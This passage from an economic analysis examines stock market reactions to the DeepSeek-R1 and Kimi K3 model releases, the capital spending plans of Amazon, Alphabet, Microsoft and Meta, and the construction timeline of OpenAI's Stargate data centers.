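| Total | −0.6% | −4.9% | −0.9% | −4.0% |

Whether a CAR of −4.0% is large depends on how much the share's returns normally vary. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, the standard deviation over three days is 2% × √3, or about 3.5%, so a three-day CAR of −4.0% is unremarkable. Dividing the CAR by this standard deviation gives the t-statistic, here about −1.2. Researchers usually look for a t-statistic above 2 or below −2. A longer window can catch a slow reaction, but it adds noise. Over six days, the standard deviation rises to 4.9%.

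### Choosing a date for R1

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, when US stock markets were closed for a holiday. Trading resumed the next day, and Nvidia's record loss came four trading days after that, on 27 January. A [−1, +1] trading-day window around the release would end on 22 January and miss the loss.

Investors could have read about R1's performance and prices all that week, but interest spread more slowly. Fortune's *DeepSeek shakes up stocks as traders fear for U.S. tech leadership* (2025) describes excitement growing over the weekend before share prices fell, and by Monday DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), which studies how discussion of R1 spread on a social network, therefore uses 27 January as its event date. The IMF (2025) even dates DeepSeek's announcement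 to that day.

A study of share prices is bound to find a fall if the researcher picks a day because prices fell on it. If one day in twenty shows an apparently significant movement by chance, the probability of finding at least one such day among six is about 26%. Nvidia's fall was far too large to explain in this way, but the delay after R1's release still makes the cause harder to establish. A window long enough to cover both dates also covers a week of other news, including the inauguration of a US president.

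### The falls of January 2025 and July 2026

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares the change in closing share prices from 24 to 27 January 2025 with the change from 15 to 17 July 2026, the days before and after Kimi K3's announcement. The January change covers one day of trading and the July change covers two.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
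| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
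| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |

The US market as a whole lost the same amount after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Companies that supply computing lost the most the first time, and two Chinese AI labs, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost the most the second time. Taboga concludes that investors took DeepSeek's low-cost claims as news that AI needed less computing than they had assumed. Kimi K3 came with no such claim, and investors took it as news that one more company could supply a model of this quality at the usual price.

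Other prices from January 2025 support the first half of this reading. Shares of American power producers had risen in 2024 because investors hoped the companies would sell electricity to data centers. On 27 January, according to S&P Global, Vistra lost more than 28%, a bigger fall than Nvidia's, and Constellation lost nearly 21%. Investors sold selectively that day. According to the IMF's breakdown of the S&P 500, information technology fell 5.6% and utilities fell 2.3%, while health care rose 2.2% and makers of everyday consumer goods rose 2.9%. One fund manager told Fortune that DeepSeek could "potentially derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain".

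Meta's small gain is also consistent with this. Meta buys a lot of computing for its own use and gives its models away, so cheaper AI would cut its costs without reducing revenue from selling models. In terms of the earlier formula, investors acted as if the elasticity of demand for AI might be below 1, in which case greater efficiency reduces total spending on computing. They may also have feared that Nvidia would have to accept lower margins, and we can't use the share price to distinguish the two concerns.

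The size of the fall is just as hard to convert into a change in expected chip sales. A 17% loss could reflect certainty among investors that Nvidia's future profits would be 17% lower or, roughly, a one-in-three chance that those profits would halve.

### What Kimi K3 offered at release

Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models in both ability and price. It scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's main index, about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Only Fable 5 did better on a separate test of long office projects, in which models prepare reports, spreadsheets and presentations.

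| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of running the index's tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu) | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
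| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

When R1 appeared, OpenAI's o1 cost 27 times as much per token as R1 did. GPT-5.6 Sol cost at most twice as much per token as Kimi K3, and Kimi K3's longer output offset part of that difference. Kimi K3 produced about 130 million output tokens on the tests, compared with a median of about 63 million for other models. Running all the tests cost 29% less with Kimi K3 than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 answered at half the speed.

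An investor might therefore see no reason to expect lower chip sales. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) went further and called K3's release good news for Nvidia's shareholders, because anyone who wants to run the full model needs several million dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's shares still fell, which Semafor attributed to fears that China was catching up.

Zhipu's shares fell after Kimi K3 replaced GLM-5.2 as the highest-scoring open-weight model, even though GLM-5.2 cost less than a third as much to test and ran five times as fast. MiniMax had the only open model that took images and video directly as input. Taboga argues that neither company had much else to sell. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have large businesses in which to use them, hardly moved. The American labs were also better protected, with established customers,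 coding products built around their models and the contractual guarantees that banks and hospitals require.

### How far the comparison holds

Taboga's figures are raw returns. An event study would subtract the return expected from the market's overall movement. As a rough adjustment, if Nvidia normally moves twice as much as the S&P 500, a 1.5% fall in the index predicts a 3% fall in Nvidia. On that assumption, Nvidia's abnormal return was −14% in January 2025 and only −1.6% in July 2026. (Nvidia is a large part of the index, so this correction removes slightly too much.) Nvidia also did nearly eight percentage points worse than the SOX index of chip makers in January, but about one point better in July.

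Other news reached investors at the same time. Taboga mentions that companies were reporting their quarterly earnings in both periods. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares more widely, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such news could have either offset or added to the reaction to a model, so the model's effect could have been larger or smaller than the raw fall in share prices.

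The table also has no January 2025 prices for Zhipu, MiniMax, OpenAI or Anthropic, which weakens the contrast between the two episodes. Its figures would look the same even if R1 had halved the expected profits of every specialized lab. The apparent shift of losses from chip makers to labs is therefore partly a change in which companies investors could sell. The evidence on American labs was thin even in July 2026, because the OpenAI and Anthropic figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes can make prices unreliable.

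Taboga's account of chips has firmer support than the claim about rival labs, because some companies have prices in both columns. Nvidia fell much further after DeepSeek-R1, when the news concerned efficiency, than after Kimi K3, when it did not. The only evidence for the claim about rival labs is from the July episode, although losses of 35% and 17% in two days are hard to attribute to the war or to a general reassessment of semiconductors.

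### Companies that use AI

Cheaper models should help companies that buy AI. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), by a doctoral student at Singapore Management University, tests this with 3,474 US companies, leaving out AI developers and makers of computer hardware. Zhao counts a company as exposed to generative AI if the technology was mentioned on its earnings calls in 2023 or 2024, which was true of 733 companies. The paper measures share price reactions from 21 to 28 January 2025, a period that includes both the first trading day after DeepSeek-R1's release and the sell-off.

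Zhao calculates expected returns from the market's movement and the usual differences in returns between small and large companies, and between shares that are cheap or expensive relative to book value. Exposed companies had a cumulative abnormal return about 1.2 percentage points higher than the rest, with a t-statistic of 2.6 after allowing for industry, size, profitability and other characteristics. On their combined market value of $16.7 trillion, the difference is worth about $200 billion, a third of what Nvidia lost in a day.

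The gain was larger among young and small companies, which have less money for AI projects, and among research-heavy companies, which may not want to send secrets to an outside provider. Both results are consistent with investors valuing a cheap model that companies could run themselves. Exposed companies kept gaining relative to the others over the following month, so the difference probably reflected more than brief excitement.

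The t-statistic nevertheless makes the result look more certain than it is. Zhao studied thousands of companies but only one event, and the share prices of companies that talk about AI tend to rise and fall together. If investors had preferred such companies that week for some unrelated reason, hundreds of them would have gained at once. Comparing companies within the same industry reduces this problem. Zhao also repeated the test on the six trading days before the release, and again with companies that had talked about tariffs instead of AI, and neither test found a significant difference. The paper is a preliminary version of dissertation work, and a good journal would probably ask for many more comparison dates.

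Zhao also finds an average abnormal return of −4.6% among the companies left out of the main sample. These are seven large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and the whole computer and electronics industries. The average therefore mostly reflects hardware makers and is little evidence about AI labs. Together, the two results suggest that investors expected value to move from the suppliers of computing to its users. That fits the view that open models make AI cheaper for customers, but at least in that week, investors did not expect the resulting extra demand to make up for the suppliers' losses.

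### Chinese shares and other releases

Li finds that Chinese suppliers of computing gained after R1's release. Among 38 Chinese companies in chips, servers and cloud computing, the average CAR was 15.1% over the window [0, +10] and 28.7% over [0, +20]. For the 99 companies that apply AI in fields such as education and health care, the figures were 4.9% and −1.4%. If R1 had simply meant that AI needs fewer chips, the computing suppliers should have fallen along with Nvidia. Investors may have concluded that a successful Chinese lab would bring business to Chinese suppliers, even if each model needed less computing. In that case, the January sell-off partly reflected expectations about who would sell the chips, which Taboga's reading leaves out.

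However, Li's numbers warrant caution. For all 152 companies, the average CAR over [0, +20] is +3.6% when the benchmark is an index of 300 large Chinese companies, but −4.2% when it is an index of 1,000 smaller ones. Li says the choice of benchmark doesn't affect the conclusion, but it reverses the sign of this average.

The t-statistics are too high as well. Li counts each of the 152 companies once for every day of an 11-day window, which gives 1,672 observations. With 152 observations, the t-statistic for the ten days after the release drops from 15.2 to about 4.6 with the first index. With the second it drops from 3.0 to about 0.9, which is no evidence of an effect. Li doesn't repeat the comparison for computing suppliers separately. Their gains are probably too large to disappear, but they could be much smaller than 28.7%.

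There is also some doubt about how much of the Chinese rally R1 caused. The IMF reports that technology shares gained 10% on the mainland and 30% in Hong Kong in the month after 27 January. They had already gained 45% and 27% in the four and a half months before that date.

*Silicon Disruption* (2025), from the same conference volume as Li's paper, finds a significant negative reaction among US semiconductor shares, consistent with the fall in the SOX index. The reaction was stronger among specialized AI companies than among larger ones. Conference proceedings usually receive a lighter review than articles in finance journals, and a negative result was almost certain after Nvidia fell 17% in a day.

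A better design averages over many releases, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) does this for 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026. It first measures which US shares tend to rise in weeks when people use more AI. Over the six trading days starting with a release, the shares most responsive to AI use beat the least responsive by 1.7% on average. Adjusting for the market and five other known patterns in returns reduces the difference to 0.9%, with a t-statistic of 1.8. The adjustment removes nearly half of the raw effect, which is a reason to be wary of unadjusted figures for a single release. The study doesn't report open and closed releases separately, so its results don't show whether investors react differently to a model that is free to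 download.

### What prices can reveal about racing

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. The January 2025 sell-off is good evidence that many investors expected R1 to reduce Nvidia's profits, and it suggests they did not foresee a rush to buy more chips in response. It is much weaker evidence about racing, because a lab that cut its safety tests to release a model sooner might not change anyone's forecast of chip sales, and the most relevant American labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not publicly traded.

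Investors also changed their minds. By April 2025, the large technology companies had reaffirmed their spending plans, according to the IMF. In July, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion, according to Brookings' *Why AI demand for energy will continue to increase*. The first reaction in January was a poor guide to later chip demand, but the sellers may still have been reasonable, since they did not yet know what the large technology companies would decide.

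A fall in share prices can still affect development by making money harder to raise. After losing 35.1% of its value, Zhipu would have to issue about 54% more shares to raise the same sum. This is one way an open model could deter investment, as Lambert expected. Companies that buy chips out of current profits are much less exposed, and the largest buyers in January 2025 were highly profitable.

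## What the largest cloud companies planned and spent

The investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 were guessing what its biggest customers would do. Two of those customers, Microsoft and Meta, reported their results two days later, and Alphabet and Amazon had followed by 6 February. The four companies planned to spend a total of more than $320 billion in 2025, at least 30% more than the year before.

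The table gives the companies' spending and plans in billions of dollars. The figures up to February 2025 come from *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (The Irish Times, 2025). Most of the later ones come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly count on the blog Platformonomics.

| | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spent in 2023 | 48 | – | – | – | 151 |
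| Spent in 2024 | 77 | 53 | 76 | 40 | 246 |
| Plan for 2025, as of February 2025 | over 100 | 75 | 80 | – | over 320 |
| Spent in July–September 2025 | 36 | 24 | 35 | 19 | 114 |
| Plan for 2026, as of January 2026 | 200 | 175–185 | 140 or more | 115–135 | 630–660 or more |
| Plan for 2026, as of July 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 175 | 130–145 | 720–745 |
| Spent in July–September 2026 | 79 | 51 | 45 | 35 | 210 |
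| Plan for 2026, as of October 2026 | 220 | 195–205 | 170 | 135–145 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's figure for 2024 is the total minus the figures for the other three companies. The amounts for the third quarter of 2025 are calculated from the growth rates reported a year later, and Microsoft's January 2026 figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

Spending rose 63% in 2024, so the boom was well under way before DeepSeek released R1. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

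The companies also spent faster than they had planned. A budget of $320 billion averages $80 billion a quarter, and they spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025. This comparison exaggerates the overshoot, because spending tends to climb during a year of rapid growth. But Microsoft also exceeded its forecast for that quarter, spending $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). Its managers had predicted $30 billion three months earlier.

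### Fiscal years, leases and definitions

S&P Global (2026) puts Microsoft's capital spending for fiscal 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) at $145.3 billion. In April 2026, Microsoft expected to spend about $190 billion in calendar 2026. Comparing the fiscal-year figure with other companies' calendar-year forecasts therefore understates Microsoft's plans by about $45 billion.

Leases complicate the capital spending figures further. A company can rent a data center for many years instead of building one. If the lease covers most of the building's useful life, accountants treat it much like a purchase and call it a finance lease. Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease as capital spending when the lease begins. It counts the rent on a shorter lease, called an operating lease, as a running cost instead.

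In July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of that life instead of all of it, so more of the company's future leases will be operating leases. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) lowered its capital spending forecast for 2026 from $190 billion to about $175 billion for this reason alone. Fortune (2026) notes that the size of the investment did not change.

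The four companies also define capital spending differently. Meta includes repayments of principal on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). Amazon's forecast of $220 billion covers cash spending only, whereas Fitzgerald adds finance leases to what Amazon has spent. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon spent roughly $179 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That would leave $41 billion of the forecast for the last quarter, about half of what Amazon spent in the third. Amazon is unlikely to cut spending that sharply when it intends to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, so the two measures probably differ substantially.

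Small gaps between published totals have similar causes. The Irish Times puts Amazon's 2024 spending at $77 billion, and the Swiss bank UBS (2025) puts it at $83 billion. Differences of this size hardly matter when spending nearly doubles in a year, but they can obscure a revision of $5 billion.

### Revisions after DeepSeek-R1

A rise in spending can't show how companies reacted to R1, because they would probably have spent more in 2025 anyway. Suppose a company plans to raise its budget from $50 billion to $70 billion, but raises it only to $60 billion because of an open release. Its spending still grows by 20%, even though the release cut $10 billion from its plan.

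A revision is the difference between two forecasts for the same year, one made before the event and one after. In the example it is −$10 billion. Growth that was already expected is in both forecasts, so it cancels out, as the market's movement does in an event study.

Alphabet announced on 4 February 2025 that it would spend $75 billion that year, 42% more than in 2024. UBS reports that the plan was almost 30% above expectations, which implies that analysts had expected about $58 billion, roughly 10% more than in 2024. Most of the increase, about $17 billion, was therefore unexpected.

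In *Staying positive on AI after big tech results*, a note from the week of the sell-off, UBS still expected the four companies to spend a total of $280 billion in 2025, 25% more than in 2024. On 7 February, after Alphabet and Amazon had reported, it raised its forecast to $302 billion, or 35% growth. Both forecasts imply that UBS counted about $224 billion of spending in 2024, not $246 billion, so its $302 billion isn't comparable with the $320 billion in the press. The ten-point increase in forecast growth is still meaningful because both forecasts start from the same base.

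These revisions are good evidence against a large and immediate cut. If R1 had convinced the companies that they needed far fewer chips, the plans they published within three weeks of its release should have shown signs of it. Smaller or slower effects could have not appeared in those plans.

The revisions are much weaker evidence that R1 *raised* spending. Alphabet's managers may have settled on $75 billion in December, in which case the figure analysts heard in February had nothing to do with DeepSeek. Nadella gave Microsoft's $80 billion figure at Davos in January, before the sell-off, and the four companies' combined plans still included it in February. Better sales don't obviously explain the higher budgets, since Microsoft and Alphabet both reported slower cloud growth than analysts had expected. A better test would compare each company's internal budget just before R1 with its budget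 a few weeks later, but outsiders can't see those budgets.

### Guidance around Kimi K3

On 29 July 2026, 13 days after the announcement of Kimi K3, Microsoft gave investors the same forecast for 2026 as it had in April, apart from the change in lease accounting.

Between January and July, Amazon and Alphabet each raised their planned capital spending by $20 billion, and Meta raised its plan by $10–15 billion. Some of the increase may date from their April results, before Kimi K3 existed. However, SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) contrasts Microsoft's steady plan with increases at some of its cloud rivals, which suggests that at least part of the extra spending was new in July.

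The midpoint of the companies' combined capital spending forecast fell by $2.5 billion, or 0.3%, between July and October. Amazon and Alphabet kept their forecasts unchanged, Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion. By October, customers had been able to download Kimi K3 for three months.

This second comparison is less informative than it looks, because the four companies had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. If all of them had cut their fourth-quarter budgets by a tenth, the forecast for the year would have fallen by only about 3%. Their plans for 2027 would be more informative, but the companies gave no figures in October. Alphabet repeated that its spending would "increase significantly", which a company could also say after cutting its plan by a tenth. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a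 trillion dollars between them in 2027.

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that the company could cut its spending plans. About two thirds of its capital spending that quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which it can order at fairly short notice. If demand weakened, she said, Microsoft would slow those purchases first and could also delay construction. An unchanged forecast therefore reflects a choice, at least in part. Other companies may have less room to change their plans. Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September.

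An analyst on the same call asked how Microsoft would benefit if its customers moved to open models. Hood answered that demand for Azure, the company's cloud service, was growing whichever model customers chose, and that the same infrastructure could run any of them. This is consistent with Stout's comparison with Linux, since Microsoft sells computing. But Microsoft is also a large investor in OpenAI, and analysts at Deutsche Bank had warned that week about both its dependence on OpenAI and the rise of open models.

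### How much of the 2026 increase was higher prices

When prices rise, a company can spend more without buying more machines. On its April call, Microsoft (2026) estimated that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion, or 13%, of the $190 billion it expected to spend.

Undoing Microsoft's lease change adds $15 billion back to the four companies' later totals. The midpoint of their combined range then rises by $100 billion, from about $645 billion in January to $745 billion in October. If component prices made up 13% of each company's budget, they would account for about $98 billion, almost the whole increase.

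That calculation is rough, because January's plans must have allowed for some of the higher prices and the other three companies may buy a different mix of equipment. Even so, they may have raised their budgets in 2026 largely to pay for machines they already wanted. Demand would still have been strong in that case, since a less determined buyer would have ordered fewer machines as prices rose. But the extra money would be poor evidence that the companies had decided to build faster after Kimi K3.

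### Microsoft's cut in October

Microsoft cut its annual guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion, the only such cut in the table that does not come from accounting. Microsoft rents some of its computing from smaller companies that own AI chips, and some of that capacity was late. According to 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, the contracts slipped into the first half of 2027. In July, Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion in capital spending for the third quarter, but it spent $45.2 billion.

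Microsoft's sales support this explanation. In July the company expected Azure's revenue to grow by about 45%, and its *FY27 Q1* results, published on the day of the cut, show growth of 48%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that IREN, one of the chip-owning companies, also postponed a revenue target into 2027. If suppliers were simply late, the missing $5 billion should appear in next year's spending.

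There are two reasons for some doubt. EconoTimes cites reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with these suppliers, so it may have been less eager for their capacity. Its commercial backlog, the revenue that business customers have committed to but Microsoft has not yet earned, also stopped growing, at $678 billion in June and $677 billion in September. Still, the new forecast left about $52 billion for the last three months of 2026, more than Microsoft spent in any earlier quarter of the year.

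### The reasons executives gave

In mid-2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argued that investing too little in AI was a greater risk than investing too much. He said this about half a year before R1, so DeepSeek can't have prompted it. The remark is consistent with racing, because a company afraid of falling behind will accept some waste. It is equally consistent with a fear of turning customers away for lack of capacity.

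After the sell-off, executives talked mostly about customer demand. Pichai, like Nadella, expected DeepSeek's methods to increase it, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, pointed to "significant signals of demand". Nadella also had a strategic reason, as he thought it would be foolish to slow down and waste the advantage Microsoft had gained by backing OpenAI early.

Hood was blunter in October 2025, when she told investors, "We know we're behind" and "We do need to spend." She was talking about Microsoft's shortage of computing capacity, not admitting to a race. The company planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% that fiscal year.

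These executives were all defending their budgets. Microsoft and Alphabet had each lost about $200 billion of market value after slow cloud growth and steep increases in spending, and Amazon's shares fell by as much as 7% after it announced its plan. An executive in that position has good reason to mention paying customers and no reason to mention a contest for superhuman AI. Fitzgerald counts uses of the word "superintelligence" in the companies' quarterly statements, and the count for Amazon and Alphabet in October 2026 was zero, as one would expect whether or not they were racing.

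Analysts, who had no budgets to defend, spoke more freely about competition. UBS expected the companies to keep paying for expensive frontier models as they pursued artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. Rishi Jaluria of RBC Capital Markets thought that if you have a chance to lead, you "can't take your foot off the gas". But analysts were only inferring the companies' motives from outside, and UBS was advising its clients to buy AI shares.

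The companies' actions are more convincing than their stated reasons, because announcing a bigger budget often hurt their share prices. Microsoft's shares rose 9% in July 2026 when it reported strong growth and kept its spending plans unchanged. Managers who wanted only to please investors in the short term would have announced smaller budgets.

Microsoft's statement that demand exceeded its computing capacity can also be checked. If it was true, new capacity should have turned into revenue quickly. Azure's growth did speed up as Microsoft added data centers, from 40% in the first quarter of 2026 to 43% in the second and 48% in the third. Nearly 90% of the company's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier model developers.

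Microsoft's backlog of future commercial orders grew by 84% in the year to June 2026, but by only 25% without OpenAI. To Microsoft, an order from OpenAI is ordinary customer demand, even if OpenAI wants the computing power to stay ahead of its rivals. Hood and Nadella could therefore be truthful in saying that they were building for their customers, while a race among those customers produced much of the demand.

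## Stargate and the time it takes to plan a data center

A company that decided to build a new data center because of DeepSeek-R1 would usually have needed more than a year to switch on its first chips. Much of the money that cloud companies spent in 2025 therefore went to projects they had chosen before the release. Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, is a good case to study because permits, equipment orders and satellite images show when work was done at its first site.

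### From the decision to a running data center

Builders measure a data center by the electricity it can use. The largest new ones need about a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. A builder needs land, permits, and power from the public grid or a plant on the site. It also has to order transformers, cooling equipment and often turbines, put up the buildings, and install the chips. Many of these steps overlap, so the slowest one determines the opening date.

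Power is often the slowest part of a data center to arrange. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by the market-research firm Cleanview, reports that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. Ohio's biggest utility stopped taking requests. Buyers of the large gas turbines used in ordinary power plants also wait up to seven years, so builders in a hurry buy smaller turbines derived from jet engines. Alphabet's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts, discloses guarantees of up to $5.7 billion to help its future electricity suppliers buy equipment with long delivery times.

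| Step | Time needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for a power plant on the site | Days to years | Six days in Abilene, Texas |
| Grid connection | 2–7 years | Northern Virginia |
| Large gas turbines | Up to 7 years | Ordinary gas power plants |
| Turbines derived from jet engines | About 9 months at first | Ordered for Abilene in December 2024, partly in place by September 2025 |
| Construction of one building | 12–16 months | Abilene's first building |
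| Installation of chips | About 3 months | Abilene, June to September 2025 |
| Start of construction to 1 GW | 1–3.6 years | Large American sites |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives the range for reaching 1 GW, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives most of the Abilene dates. Some of these dates are estimates. When Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after workers finish the roof. The forecaster FutureSearch (2026) gives a similar range for whole sites, 18 to 36 months from ground-breaking to full operation.

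Companies rarely publish how long they wait for chips. Hood's remark that Microsoft can order processors at fairly short notice suggests that buildings and power usually take longer.

### Which spending could have responded to R1

Capital spending falls between the decision to build and the first use of the equipment. A company creates a commitment when it signs an order. The cost becomes capex when the supplier delivers, and the equipment may then sit unused for a long time. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an account of the big buyers' filings, reports that Alphabet owned $145 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of September 2026. That was more than the $132 billion it had spent in the first nine months of the year.

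Chips are the last part of a data center to arrive and the most expensive. Fitzgerald reports that servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026. A company can change its chip orders within months. But extra chips are useless without a finished building and enough electricity, so the company can cut its spending faster than it can raise it.

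| Period | Spending that R1 could have changed |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | Very little, apart from orders that companies could still cancel or postpone |
| April–December 2025 | Chips for buildings already under construction, and the first work on new sites |
| January–September 2026 | Chips for buildings begun in early 2025 on sites that already had a source of power |
| October 2026–2027 | Chips for new sites with their own power plants |
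| 2027–2032 | New sites that joined the queue for the grid after R1 |

The periods are approximate because they assume a company made its decision within weeks of the release and then faced the waiting times in the first table. They make 2025 spending a fair test of whether R1 led to a sharp cut, which it did not, but a much poorer test of whether it led companies to build more. A company that chose a site in response to R1 would have spent most of the money for it from late 2026 onward, after component prices had risen and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.

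### Stargate before the announcement

The name Stargate first appeared in the press ten months before R1 was released. Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024) relayed a report by the technology publication The Information that the two companies were planning a project that could cost up to $100 billion, including a supercomputer called Stargate that would start up in 2028. Llama 3.1 came out four months after that report, so neither it nor R1 can have prompted the plan.

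Work in Abilene also began well before R1. Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

- May 2024: workers began clearing land for the first two buildings. The site already had a 200-megawatt substation from 2022.
- August 2024: Crusoe applied for a permit to build a 360-megawatt gas power plant and received it six days later.
- September 2024: Crusoe started putting up the first two buildings.
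- December 2024: Crusoe ordered ten turbines.
- 21 January 2025: OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House.
- March 2025: Crusoe began the third and fourth buildings.
- June 2025: Oracle delivered the first racks of chips, and Crusoe ordered 19 more turbines.
- September 2025: the first building was fully operational.

The first chips at Abilene started work eight months after R1's release, in a building that Crusoe had begun four months before the release. In Oracle's accounts, the chips would count as spending after R1, although the project began before it.

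Simply comparing turbine orders before and after R1 can be misleading. Crusoe bought nearly twice as many turbines after the release as it had before, but it bought them for a site whose later buildings were already in the plans, and nothing in the sequence of dates indicates that DeepSeek affected the order.

### The announcement and R1

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati investor MGX were to provide the first equity. Microsoft, which would have paid for the project reported in 2024, was now only one of several technology partners. According to the announcement, construction was under way in Texas.

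DeepSeek had released R1 the day before the Stargate announcement, and Nvidia's record loss came six days after it. Four investors could not have negotiated a plan of this size overnight, so the announcement can't have been a considered response to R1. The partners may have known about DeepSeek's V3, which had been public since December, but the Abilene permits and the 2024 reports show that they already wanted to build on this scale.

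The announcement used the language of a race. OpenAI promised to "secure American leadership in AI", and President Trump said the company would move "very, very quickly", as Just Security recorded. These statements came before the sell-off made DeepSeek famous, so fear of foreign competition was part of the public case for Stargate even without R1. They are weaker evidence of what the investors wanted, because companies announcing a project beside a president have an obvious reason to talk about national leadership.

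### What the companies have built

The joint venture was slow to take shape. While Abilene was still under construction, heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the venture had not yet signed any contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. In September 2025 the three companies named five more sites. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025) put the planned total at 7 GW and more than $400 billion over three years. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites as of April 2026, with their construction dates.

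| Site | Construction began | Planned power (GW) | Expected completion, as of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Q2 2024 | 1.2 | Q3 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 2.0 | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | 1.2 | Q4 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | 2.2 | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | 1.4 | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | under 0.3 | Unknown |
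| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | 1.3 | Q4 2028 |

Six of the seven sites, with close to 90% of the planned power, date from after R1. But OpenAI had announced the $500 billion total before any of those six existed, and it was already evaluating sites across the country. The construction dates alone therefore don't show that DeepSeek set off a building boom.

Abilene is the only one of the seven known to be running. In September 2026 Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two were operational by 1 November. Epoch AI also estimates that the finished site cost $31.2 billion, including chips. That is about 6% of the $500 billion and less than a third of the $100 billion promised "immediately", though the partners have also spent on sites that are not yet running.

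The Shackelford County site, which is expected to cost $53 billion, had no computing power online in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. In March 2026, New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline that would supply the site there. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the New Mexico site could open one or two years late, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). At Lordstown, builders had cleared some land by April but had not visibly started on a large data center.

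OpenAI has also signed up for far more than it has built. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), which is more power than the seven sites combined. FutureSearch expected OpenAI to have only about 2.2 GW in operation by the end of 2027. The release of Kimi K3, a strong open model, a month before the lease did not stop OpenAI from signing, but the two sides had probably been negotiating since before the release.

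### Commitments of more than $3 trillion

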